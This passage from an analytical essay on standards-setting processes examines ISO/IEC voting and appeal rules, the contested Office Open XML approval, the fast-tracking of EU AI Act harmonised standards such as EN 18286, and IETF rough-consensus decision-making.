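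A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without a technical comment.

Suppose 40 national bodies vote. Thirty are participating members, who split 20 to 10, and the other ten split 9 to 1. The participating members have just reached two thirds. But there are 11 votes against out of 40, or 27.5%, so the draft fails. Now suppose that some of the ten participating members who voted against gave no technical comment:

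| Votes against without a technical comment | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | Fails |
| One | 20 of 29 (69.0%) | 10 of 39 (25.6%) | Fails |
| Two | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 9 of 38 (23.7%) | Passes |

No country has changed its mind between the first row and the last. The rule makes opponents explain what is wrong, which gives the committee something to fix. It disadvantages countries that have few experts to write the explanation, and those whose real objection is that the standard should not exist. An abstention has the same effect on the count as an unexplained vote against, so an opponent that abstains to be diplomatic can help a draft pass.

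The duty to reply continues after a favourable vote. Within twelve weeks the secretariat must produce a report that gives the chair's decision on what to do next and reproduces every comment with the secretariat's observations on it. The committee must also try to resolve the votes against. Two participating members can again force a meeting if they disagree with the chair's decision.

If the draft passed and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it needs technical changes, the revised text normally goes out as a final draft, though the chair may instead hold one more eight-week enquiry vote. If the draft failed, the chair can put a revised version to another eight-week vote, return it to the committee stage, propose it as a Technical Specification or let the committee cancel the project.

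The final draft goes to all national bodies for a six-week vote under the same thresholds. Nobody can make technical changes to it. The voting form marks every comment at this stage "noted for future consideration", and the organisation's central office keeps the comments for the next review of the standard. No comments are lost, but for a fast-moving subject the wait could be too long, because the first review of a new standard may come as late as five years after publication. The committee can start the review earlier. It can also amend only part of a standard, which closes the rest of the text to comment and keeps old arguments from starting again.

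### Eighty weeks, and a limit of 36 months

The Directives set a time limit for nearly every step. With the default period for commenting on the committee draft, and the maximum or fixed period for everything after it, they add up as follows:

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Members comment on the committee draft | 8 |
| Secretariat compiles the comments | 4 |
| Secretariat submits the enquiry draft after consensus | 16 |
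| National bodies vote on the enquiry draft | 12 |
| Secretariat prepares the final text | 16 |
| Central office sends out the final draft | 12 |
| National bodies vote on the final draft | 6 |
| Central office corrects and publishes | 6 |
| **Total** | **80** |

The 80 weeks, about a year and a half, do not include the time the committee spends resolving comments on its own draft. A second committee draft could add up to 24 weeks, with 12 to issue it, 8 for comments and 4 to compile them. If the enquiry vote produces no technical changes, the project skips the final draft and its vote, which saves 18 weeks. By comparison, the EU's experts took 49 weeks from the call for participants to the finished Code.

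The central office automatically cancels any project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, or the enquiry stage six months before that limit. The committee can get one extension of up to twelve months. If every step takes as long as in the table, reaching the final-draft stage takes 56 of the 156 weeks, which leaves about 100 for writing the first draft and settling objections.

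Members who want no standard benefit when a project is cancelled, and ISO and IEC have no backstop. The two bodies rely on the chair's power to proceed over an unresolved objection, and on the voting thresholds, to stop a small group from delaying a project until it is cancelled.

### Three levels of appeal

A national body whose objection is rejected has eight weeks to appeal. Appeals against a subcommittee's decision go to the technical committee above it, those against a technical committee's decision go to the technical management board, and those against the management board's decision go to the ISO Council or the IEC Board, whose decision is final.

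The appellant must argue that the committee broke the rules, or that its decision is not in the best interests of trade or of public concerns such as safety, health or the environment. Appeals may be technical, so the people who hear them can rule on the substance, unlike the panel in the clause 12 example. But an appeal against a draft must also raise a question of principle, or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. A country that objects only because it thinks a test limit in the draft is too high would probably not meet this requirement.

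The chief executive has four weeks to pass an appeal to the technical management board, which hears both sides at its next meeting. A further appeal to the council can take up to eight weeks to file, four to pass on and twelve to decide. Work on the document continues during an appeal, through the vote on the final draft, and only publication has to wait. An early appeal therefore delays the project little, but one against the final vote could hold up the standard for months.

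### Office Open XML and the failed ballot

Office Open XML is the file format that Microsoft developed for its Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. In 2006 Microsoft took it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard in December and immediately submitted it to ISO and IEC. The specification ran to about 6,000 pages. ISO and IEC already had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), and critics asked why the world needed two. ISO's approval was also likely to help Microsoft win government contracts.

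Ecma used a "fast track" that the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology had at the time. An approved organisation could submit a finished standard directly as a draft international standard (DIS), the older name for an enquiry draft, skipping the committee stage at which members normally work through their objections. National bodies had 30 days to report any contradiction with existing standards. Twenty replied, and Ecma answered each of them. According to a later memo by the chief executives of ISO and IEC, reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), the officials in charge decided that only the national bodies could settle the points raised and opened a five-month ballot on DIS 29500.

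The ballot closed on 2 September 2007 and the draft failed both tests. Only 53% of the participating members' votes were in favour, short of the required two thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, one point over the 25% limit, according to the ISO announcement in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007).

Under the fast-track rules, the standard could still pass after the failed ballot. A ballot resolution meeting would consider changes to the text, and each national body would then have 30 days to change its vote. The national bodies had sent about 3,500 comments with their votes. Ecma's editors removed the duplicates, sorted the rest into 1,027 issues and wrote a response to each. Tim Bray, a software developer who attended the meeting as a delegate, described the editors as mostly Microsoft people, but found the grouping sensible and most of the responses constructive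 (Bray, 2008, *BRM narrative*).

### Five days in Geneva

The meeting ran from 25 to 29 February 2008. Alex Brown, who chaired it, had set out the ground rules three months earlier in *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting* (Brown, 2007). He excluded press and observers and ruled out recording. Delegates could discuss only changes that would lead to an editing instruction. Ecma would send out its responses by 14 January, six weeks before the meeting, and there would be no further ballot on the revised text. If the week was too short to deal with a country's concerns, its remedy was to vote against the draft.

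Delegations from 33 countries attended, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *OOXML*. The South African standards body later calculated that five eight-hour days would have given delegates less than two and a half minutes for each response. Brown went round the table in alphabetical order and let each country raise the responses that mattered most to it, rather than taking every response in turn. By Bray's account, the delegates worked hard and agreed on dozens of improvements, including large ones such as reorganising the specification and making it work better for people with disabilities. Most of these passed by consensus.

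That left the great majority of responses untouched, and a change would go into the text only if delegates voted for it. The delegates spent half of Wednesday deciding how to vote on these responses, according to Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting*. They settled on a single ballot paper, on which each delegation could approve or reject individual responses and set a default for all the others. Twenty-nine delegations supported this method, none opposed it and two abstained.

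The appellants counted the undiscussed responses differently. South Africa said the meeting had discussed only 67 of the 1,027. Brazil said the meeting had dealt with 189 in some way, mostly by block vote, and had left the other 838, about 82%, to the ballot paper without discussion.

The blanket vote also had little support. Of the 32 delegations in *Showdown in Geneva*'s breakdown, six voted for the remaining responses, four voted against, 18 abstained and four refused to register a vote. Participating members alone split four to four. Critics argued that under the committee's normal rules for meetings only participating members should have counted, and a tie would not have approved anything. The chief executives replied that all 87 national bodies in the 2007 ballot were entitled to attend, that the normal rule would have disenfranchised many of them, and that Brown had announced the arrangement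 months in advance.

Bray pointed out that an imperfect response from Ecma was usually better than the passage it replaced, so approving the responses was a reasonable choice for delegates who had run out of time. But it meant that Ecma, which had proposed the standard, wrote both the text and, for most comments, the final answer to objections.

### The second result and the four appeals

By the end of the 30 days, on 29 March 2008, enough countries had changed their votes for the standard to pass. ISO (2008) announced that 75% of the participating members' votes were in favour and 14% of all votes were against. Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard* put the votes against at ten of 71. The day before the announcement, Microsoft's *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) had reported 86% support among all national bodies that voted yes or no,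 which is consistent with ISO's figures. China, India, Brazil, Canada, South Africa and Iran were among those still against, according to OpenDoc Society's *News flash* (2008), which called the result one of the worst ever for a standard that passed in the committee.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, complaining that national bodies had received too much information in too little time, that the blanket vote had replaced discussion, and that officials had not properly addressed the alleged contradictions. They also objected that no complete revised text existed. The fast-track rules called for one within a month of the meeting, but national bodies had to reconsider their votes using the original 6,000 pages and a list of changes.

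In their memo, the chief executives of ISO and IEC answered each ground of appeal and recommended that the appeals go no further. They answered several grounds by saying that national bodies were responsible for judging whether there had been enough time and whether the document was ready, and had done so by voting. The chief executives conceded that the final text had not been released but called this irrelevant, because the rules based the vote on the original draft and the meeting's decisions. They also noted that Brazil was not a participating member of the joint committee and so technically had no right to appeal.

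The management boards of both organisations then voted by correspondence on whether the appeals should go to a conciliation panel. An appeal needed the support of two thirds of a board, and none got it. On 15 August ISO and IEC cleared the standard for publication, according to the release in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*.

The ballot paper was confusing because it asked the boards both whether to stop each appeal and whether to process it. Andy Updegrove, a lawyer who writes about standards, obtained the IEC figures and found that the answers to the two questions did not match (Updegrove, 2008, *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals*). Exactly two thirds voted to stop Brazil's appeal, with eight members in favour and four against. Brazil, which had a seat on the board, was one of the four. India's appeal had the least support, with only Canada and Great Britain against stopping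 it.

### What each side concluded

Defenders of the process had a strong legal case. The rules provided for a ballot, a meeting and a period for reconsidering votes, and ISO and IEC provided all three. Jason Matusow of Microsoft argued that Ecma had satisfied many national bodies before the Geneva meeting, and that the meeting was for the issues they still cared about, which each delegation could choose for itself. The chief executives made a similar point about priorities in their memo. On this view, the 838 responses were largely ones that nobody had thought worth raising.

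That is probably true of many of them, since delegations were unlikely to use their few turns on answers they were happy with, but it can't be true of all. Bray described delegates' distress as time ran out on proposals that would have improved the text, and Brazil said that the chair had told it to prepare a proposal for the last day and then refused to hear it for lack of time. Bray concluded that the text had got better but the process was "irretrievably broken", because no group could revise a specification of that size in the time allowed. He already had a low opinion of Ecma, but he praised the delegates, including Microsoft's, which makes him a more convincing witness than most.

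Critics also charged that companies had influenced the national bodies themselves. South Africa complained of "committee stuffing", the sudden arrival of new members in time for the vote, and asked for a minimum period of participation before a country could vote on a fast-track draft. EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO* reported that the European Commission had asked several national standards bodies, including Norway's, about alleged irregularities. The chief executives' reply that the national bodies had decided does not answer this charge, because it assumes that each national vote was sound.

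The dispute left ISO with less goodwill in the countries that had lost. In September 2008 six ISO members publicly questioned the organization's relevance, according to InternetNews' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008).

Every comment on DIS 29500 received a response, but nobody had time to check whether the responses were any good. A frontier AI code whose drafters promised to answer every comment could similarly end up with a complete register of responses but very little discussion of them.

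### What the current rules would change

The 2026 Directives would probably have produced a different result in September 2007. A finished document from an outside organisation now goes through an "adoption process", which begins with a four-week ballot on whether to consider it. Two thirds of the participating members who vote must agree. The 53% who approved the draft in 2007 were voting on a different question, but the figure suggests that Office Open XML might have failed this first ballot.

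If it had survived that ballot and then failed the enquiry vote, the adoption process would have ended there. The current rules do not provide for a meeting like the one in Geneva or give countries 30 days to change their votes. Office Open XML could then have become a standard only as an ordinary project, which is slower, provided that the submitter had allowed for this on the form and there was enough support. Members would have voted at the end on a finished text that nobody could change. Even a draft that passes its enquiry vote loses the fast route if the comments show that it needs immediate technical changes.

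South Africa wanted ISO and IEC to ban blanket votes. The current adoption process no longer includes the meeting at which the 2008 vote took place, but although all comments must still receive a response, there is still no minimum amount of discussion. Reviewers also have less time to read, because the enquiry vote now lasts twelve weeks instead of five months. A national body reviewing 6,000 pages would have to read 500 a week.

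Appellants would get a better hearing today. The technical management board now has to take up an appeal at its next meeting and let both sides argue their case, whereas in 2008 the boards voted by correspondence on whether the appeals deserved further consideration. People who voted on the standard can still help decide the appeal, since the appeals clause doesn't require them to stand aside. Sweden, a board member in 2008, opposed all four appeals but asked ISO and IEC to review the joint committee's separate rules and align them better with the general Directives. The 2026 edition puts them all in one text.

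The public would probably learn less about such a meeting now than it did in 2008. Much of what outsiders know about the Geneva meeting comes from delegates such as Bray, who withheld the names of countries but described the proposals and the arguments. A delegate who published the same account today would probably break the current ban on commenting publicly on other participants' contributions.

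## European standards for the AI Act: publishing first and answering comments later

ISO and IEC defer comments to a standard's next revision only at the last vote, after their members have debated the text and voted on it once. In October 2025 the European standards bodies decided to do this a stage earlier for the standards supporting the AI Act. If a draft passed its public enquiry, they would publish it and deal with the comments in the next version.

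The decision came from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. JTC 21 writes standards for "high-risk" AI systems, a class in the AI Act that includes software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models instead, but JTC 21 had much the same problem as the Code's chairs. A legal deadline was approaching, and the committee had more comments than it could easily answer.

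### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, and a standard can spell out what that involves.

The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard, checks the finished text against the request and the law, and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then gives a "presumption of conformity", so a company that follows it counts as having met the matching legal duty. Companies are allowed to comply in another way, but in practice they may have no alternative, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter with which European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened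 an inquiry into the AI standards.

Private organisations therefore write texts with legal force. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the European Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 it ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have access to them. In its reply to Anjinho, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. On this view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions never become part of it, and neither would a comment or the answer to it.

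An objector who can persuade a government has another chance after a standard is cited. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Restricting a citation could let the Commission deal with one faulty clause and leave the rest in force, which it had said it could not do with the Code of Practice.

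Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" to replace inadequate standards. In February 2026 it was worried about the delays but had no plans to write any. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient.

### From enquiry to formal vote

Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft in one of JTC 21's working groups. The draft then goes to public enquiry in 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Anyone in those countries can comment through their national body without being a member, but some bodies close their consultations before the common deadline.

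The national bodies also vote on the draft, which must pass both a count of the members in favour and a count weighted by population. The committee then resolves the comments and sends the revised text to the same members for a formal vote. If they approve it, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

### Why the work fell behind

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. A second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect. At the start of autumn 2025, none of the requested drafts had reached public enquiry.

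In a presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee's secretariat said the delay arose because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise when the committee met in Copenhagen that November, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness and runs the newsletter's secretariat.

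The number of participants can't be the main cause. About 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting, far fewer than took part in the much quicker Code of Practice. The Code's participants only advised its authors, whereas JTC 21's experts have to agree with one another on a whole set of standards. The complaints about newcomers and about a shortage of expertise are also compatible, because a committee can have many members but few who understand both how AI systems fail and how to write a requirement that an auditor can check.

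Comments also took up time. The secretariat asked national bodies to make sure their comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some earlier comments fell short.

The Commission caused part of the delay. It made its first request more than a year before the AI Act was published in July 2024, so the experts began work on a law still under negotiation. The original deadline left them nine months with the final text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, as a way of meeting Article 17 because it uses a different concept of risk, so JTC 21 had to write its own standard.

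The Commission then decided to assess every requested standard before its enquiry as well as at the end. Its review of the cybersecurity draft in late 2025 led the drafters to rewrite it extensively. This slowed the work but was probably worthwhile. In earlier years, when the Commission relied on outside consultants, finished standards often turned out to be unfit for citation, and it is better to learn of such problems before 34 countries have voted.

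### Reconsideration requests and time limits

By then the working groups had a quicker way to process comments. The editor of a draft proposes an answer to each one and circulates the answers with a revised text. Anyone who disagrees with an answer can file a "reconsideration request" by a set date, and the group meets to go through the requests.

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gives the dates for a two-part standard on trustworthy AI. For the part on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor's answers went out in December 2025, requests closed on 4 January, and the group reviewed them on 7 and 9 January. For the part on accuracy and robustness, requests closed on 27 January and the first review meeting was held the next day.

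In effect, the editor's answer stands unless someone disputes it. The group can then spend its meetings on real disagreements, which delegates in Geneva struggled to do on Office Open XML. But the method favours people who are paid to follow the draft. A company's standards expert can check hundreds of answers over the Christmas holidays more easily than a charity volunteer can.

It also saves less time when members dispute many answers. The draft on risk management drew more than 400 reconsideration requests. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would take 67 hours, or more than eight working days. The group worked through them clause by clause during the autumn and finished the draft in December. To save time, it had set aside earlier contributions for a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up as a separate project in 2026. That is a reasonable way to postpone a comment, because the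 people who made the proposal know what happened to it.

In Copenhagen, the committee received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. These limits can hurry the experts but do not bind the Commission. As of December, the two trustworthiness drafts were scheduled to go to enquiry on 23 January and 11 February. By February, one was awaiting the Commission's assessment and the other was about to be submitted for it.

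### The October 2025 decision

On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the work of all their committees, stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through their enquiries and the working groups had resolved the comments.

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October they adopted what they called an exceptional package, to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two measures:

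- JTC 21 would set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these for information and final comments before the enquiry.
- If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. They would address the comments in the next version, which JTC 21 would begin preparing immediately after publication.

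Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* that many experts on the committee strongly opposed the package. Critics said it broke the bodies' own rules and disregarded comments. They could cite the internal regulations, which describe making a European standard as an enquiry followed by a formal vote.

CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary and responded to an urgent need. They had consulted the four EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, small firms and environmental groups in standard-setting. They said the drafting group would only consolidate the texts, the working groups would still see them, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. Commission officials supported the package. According to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter, the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan that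 took the experts' concerns into account.

The drafting group is the easier measure to defend, because a few people write a text faster than a large meeting does. The others could still comment afterwards, as participants in the Code did.

The case for skipping the vote is weaker. ISO and IEC also skip their final vote, but only when the enquiry shows that the draft needs no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC proposed to skip it even if commenters had found mistakes. An enquiry open to everyone is much less useful when no comment can change the text before publication.

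The October decision also gave national bodies a reason to vote against drafts they broadly supported. Normally, such a body can vote yes, attach a comment about an error and expect the committee to deal with it before the second vote. Under the decision, a yes vote would help to publish the draft with the error in it, so a body could get its comment answered before publication only by voting against the draft.

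After citation, a company could follow the faulty clause and still count as complying with the law until a new version replaced it. The boards set no date for that version. The Commission's review before citation is only a partial safeguard, because it checks whether a standard matches the legislation and the request, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content beyond that.

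### EN 18286, the first standard through

EN 18286, on the quality management systems that Article 17 requires, was the first requested standard to reach public enquiry. Its scope includes who is responsible for what inside a company, how the company manages data and changes to its AI systems, and how it reports serious incidents. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards' meeting began. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026.

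The national bodies rejected the draft, which fell short on both the number of members in favour and the count weighted by population. They also submitted 1,288 comments. Unanimity among the experts had not predicted the vote, perhaps because a national body has to consider the views of many people who never attended the working group. Some countries may also have voted against the draft to make sure their comments were answered.

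Because the enquiry had failed, CEN and CENELEC could not skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 had to resolve the comments first. Within weeks the editor had proposed a resolution for each of the 1,288 comments. The group then set aside 2 to 6 March to examine the reconsideration requests at a meeting held in London and online. Discussing every comment in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each.

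The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and this time the standard passed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, which represents consumers, with contributing from the beginning. CEN and CENELEC announced the standard's publication at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited the standard, and according to Digital Policy Alert it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. That was exactly a year after the working group had agreed on the first draft.

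At least one change was to the scope. The enquiry draft was meant for organisations that provide AI systems in general. The final version is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, which is closer to what Article 17 requires.

Publishing first could have saved at most twenty weeks on EN 18286, the time between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote. The Commission had requested the standard three years earlier. In those twenty weeks, the committee turned a text that its members had rejected into one that they approved. The time still mattered because the legal deadline was only months away, but most of the delay had built up before any national body was asked to vote.

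JTC 21 also resolved comments on a draft standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which had passed its enquiry. The editor published proposed answers on 13 January 2026, and the group scheduled a meeting on the disputed ones for 12 February. This standard was less urgent than those for high-risk systems. The high-risk drafts on risk management and on logging, transparency and human oversight were still under development after EN 18286 came out, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website.

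### Moving the legal deadline

While the committee was trying to catch up with the law, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed applying the high-risk rules only once companies had the standards and other support they needed to comply. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, so companies can use EN 18286 before they have to comply with Article 17.

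It makes sense to wait for standards, because without them each company has to guess what a broadly worded duty requires, and a wrong guess hurts small companies most. But a company that doesn't want the duty then gains from every month of argument over the standard. A law that waits for standards therefore needs a final date on which the duty takes effect, whether or not they are ready.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the reform proposal

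Outsiders can compare the enquiry draft of EN 18286 with the final standard, but they can't see why the committee accepted one comment and rejected another. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies involved. Their code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal other attendees' identities or employers when sharing information that isn't in the official minutes.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the two groups that had complained about access to the Code's chairs, filed a complaint with the Ombudsman about this secrecy. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September.

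The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not have the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair reason not to ban interested experts, but it does not explain why the public should not know who they are.

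As evidence that interests were balanced, the Commission cited a survey in which more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and universities or were independent. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems because only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, the newsletter warned that they might not be representative, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with undisclosed clients. The Commission's better evidence was that an organisation for small firms chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

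Anjinho accepted part of this in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and what it had done to include different groups. She considered the issue of agendas, minutes and membership unresolved, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

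European Ombudsman Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions, which the Commission is free to ignore. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

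In October, the month before that decision, the Commission had proposed reforming European standard-setting. In its June 2025 evaluation of the current regulation, which dates from 2012, it had found that the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment still struggled with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. The Commission treats the standards bodies' rules of procedure as an internal matter, so a firm duty to publish minutes, or the reasons for rejecting a comment, would probably have to come from new legislation.

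## The IETF: rough consensus, and the dispute over post-quantum encryption in TLS

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the rules computers follow to communicate over the internet, works on public mailing lists. Anyone can read its arguments as they happen, whereas outsiders cannot see why a European standards committee rejected a comment. The IETF has no members, and its working groups take no formal votes. A chair decides when a group has "rough consensus", meaning the group has considered and answered every objection, though it need not have accepted any of them.

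This gives the chairs a lot of discretion. In April 2025 a working group's chairs declared consensus on a short draft about encryption, and a cryptographer who disagreed spent more than fourteen months appealing.

### How a document moves through the IETF

Each working group has its own mailing list and one or more chairs. Anyone can subscribe and argue, and people speak for themselves, not for a company or a country. At ISO, the microbiologist with comment 212 would have needed a national body to submit it, but at the IETF they could have emailed it to the list.

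Working groups belong to areas, such as security, and each area has one or more area directors. Together the area directors form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves documents.

A proposal starts as somebody's personal draft. The chairs ask the working group whether to adopt it, and after adoption the group controls the text. When the text looks finished, the chairs announce a working group last call, a period for any remaining objections. If they find rough consensus, they send the document to the IESG, which normally holds another last call for the whole IETF and then decides whether to approve it. The IETF publishes approved documents as RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), some of which are standards while others are "informational".

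### A hundred for and five against

Dave Clark, a computer scientist, gave the IETF its motto in 1992, saying that it rejects "kings, presidents and voting" and believes in "rough consensus and running code". Pete Resnick, an engineer at Qualcomm who was then a member of the IESG, explained what the motto means for a chair in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014). He thought many IETF decisions had become votes in all but name. Voting makes little sense in the IETF because it has no members, so nobody can say who has a vote.

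Resnick argued that chairs go wrong when they look for agreement. If a chair asks whether everyone is OK with format A, several people will object. Even more may object to format B, and the group will seem deadlocked. He advised asking instead whether anyone cannot live with format A, and why. People who merely prefer B will mostly keep quiet, and the rest will have to name a fault that the group can examine.

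Resnick tests the idea on two extreme cases. In the first, nearly everyone in a working group of over a hundred active participants supports a new protocol, but about five people object that it will congest the network and cannot back off when it does. Nobody answers them. The chair holds a last call, and a hundred people write that the document is ready. He concludes that the group does not have even rough consensus, because nobody has dealt with the congestion problem.

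The other group is small, and half a dozen experts do all the work. One of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on that expert's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm works acceptably on that hardware too, and that a new one carries more risk. The chair finds rough consensus to keep the old one. The objector then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post in favour of the new algorithm. None of them replies when the chair asks for further information. Resnick thinks the chair may still declare rough consensus, because the group has answered the objection and the hundred messages added nothing new.

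In both cases the group must answer an objection on its technical merits but need not accommodate it. The chair has to be satisfied that the group weighed the objection and understood the consequences of rejecting it, and that the result still meets the technical requirements. The objector should get a reasoned explanation. An objection still needs an answer if the objector gives up from exhaustion or drops it in exchange for a concession elsewhere.

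Under ISO and IEC rules, opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it. Under Resnick's rule, an objection counts until the group has answered it, whether it comes from one person or an entire industry. Packing a meeting, as South Africa said companies had done before the Office Open XML vote, would therefore gain nothing. But a chair who can overrule a hundred people must be technically competent and able to withstand criticism, and Resnick admitted that an appeals body would find such a case incredibly difficult to sort out.

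### Criticism of RFC 7282

The last call on Resnick's own draft ran for four weeks in October and November 2013. According to the IETF's drafting history (2014), Jari Arkko, who handled the document for the IESG, afterwards advised Resnick to act on several criticisms from Dave Crocker, another participant. The IESG raised more criticisms when it balloted on the draft in late November. Adrian Farrel found it ironic that a document about consensus had "debatable consensus on its content", since it mostly set out Resnick's views.

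Farrel also objected to a passage in Resnick's draft that let a chair overrule an objector if the "vast majority" of the group thought the trade-off worthwhile. He said this was a vote, and asked whether "vast majority" meant more than 65% or more than 75%. The published version keeps the phrase, but adds that even a vast majority may not be necessary. Stephen Farrell, another member, thought it idealistic to say that horse-trading had no place in consensus decisions. Benoît Claise objected to counting only "well-informed" responses, because a product's marketing manager is well informed about the product, and suggested "well-argumented" instead.

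In a discussion about urgent decisions, Farrel and Resnick concluded that a group could publish with an issue unresolved if it noted the issue in the RFC and planned to return to it. This approach would suit any code with a legal deadline.

Resnick wrote in the RFC that "many of our current practices are not consistent with these principles". The document is informational and changes no procedure, so a chair can ignore it without breaking a rule. The IETF's formal guidelines for working groups, RFC 2418, are less helpful. They state that 51% is not rough consensus and that 99% is better than rough, but set no threshold in between.

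### Five levels of appeal

Section 6.5 of RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 rules for its standards process, lets anyone dispute a working group's recommendation, even if they took no part in the group. An objector can argue that the group did not adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to put the result in jeopardy.

| Step | Who hears the objection | What they can do |
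|---|---|---|
| 1 | The working group's chairs | Discuss it, with the whole group if they wish |
| 2 | The area director or directors | Try to resolve it |
| 3 | The IESG | Review it in a manner of its own choosing |
| 4 | The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) | Give a final ruling on procedure and technical merit |
| 5 | The trustees of the Internet Society | Rule on complaints that the procedures themselves are inadequate |

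If the IESG broke the rules, the IAB, a committee that oversees the internet's technical architecture, can annul its decision and restore the earlier position. The IAB cannot make a new decision in the IESG's place, as btw.media's *The appeal that takes longer than the implementation* explains. An appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, the nonprofit that supports the IETF, has to claim that the rules themselves fail to protect people's rights in a fair and open process. The trustees do not rehear a lost technical argument.

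Under RFC 2026, anyone appealing a decision has two months after it becomes public to do so. The bodies that hear the appeal only have to decide within "a reasonable period of time". The RFC deliberately sets no maximum, to leave room for agreement, whereas ISO gives its council twelve weeks. Section 6.5 of the RFC does not suspend work on the disputed document during an appeal.

btw.media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector* points out another weakness, which is that the institutions reviewing one another's decisions are closely connected.

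### One lock or two

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that secures web connections. When a browser contacts a website, the two sides first agree on a secret key. For years they mostly did this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. An eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST standardised a replacement called ML-KEM, which is based on a different kind of mathematics, lattices.

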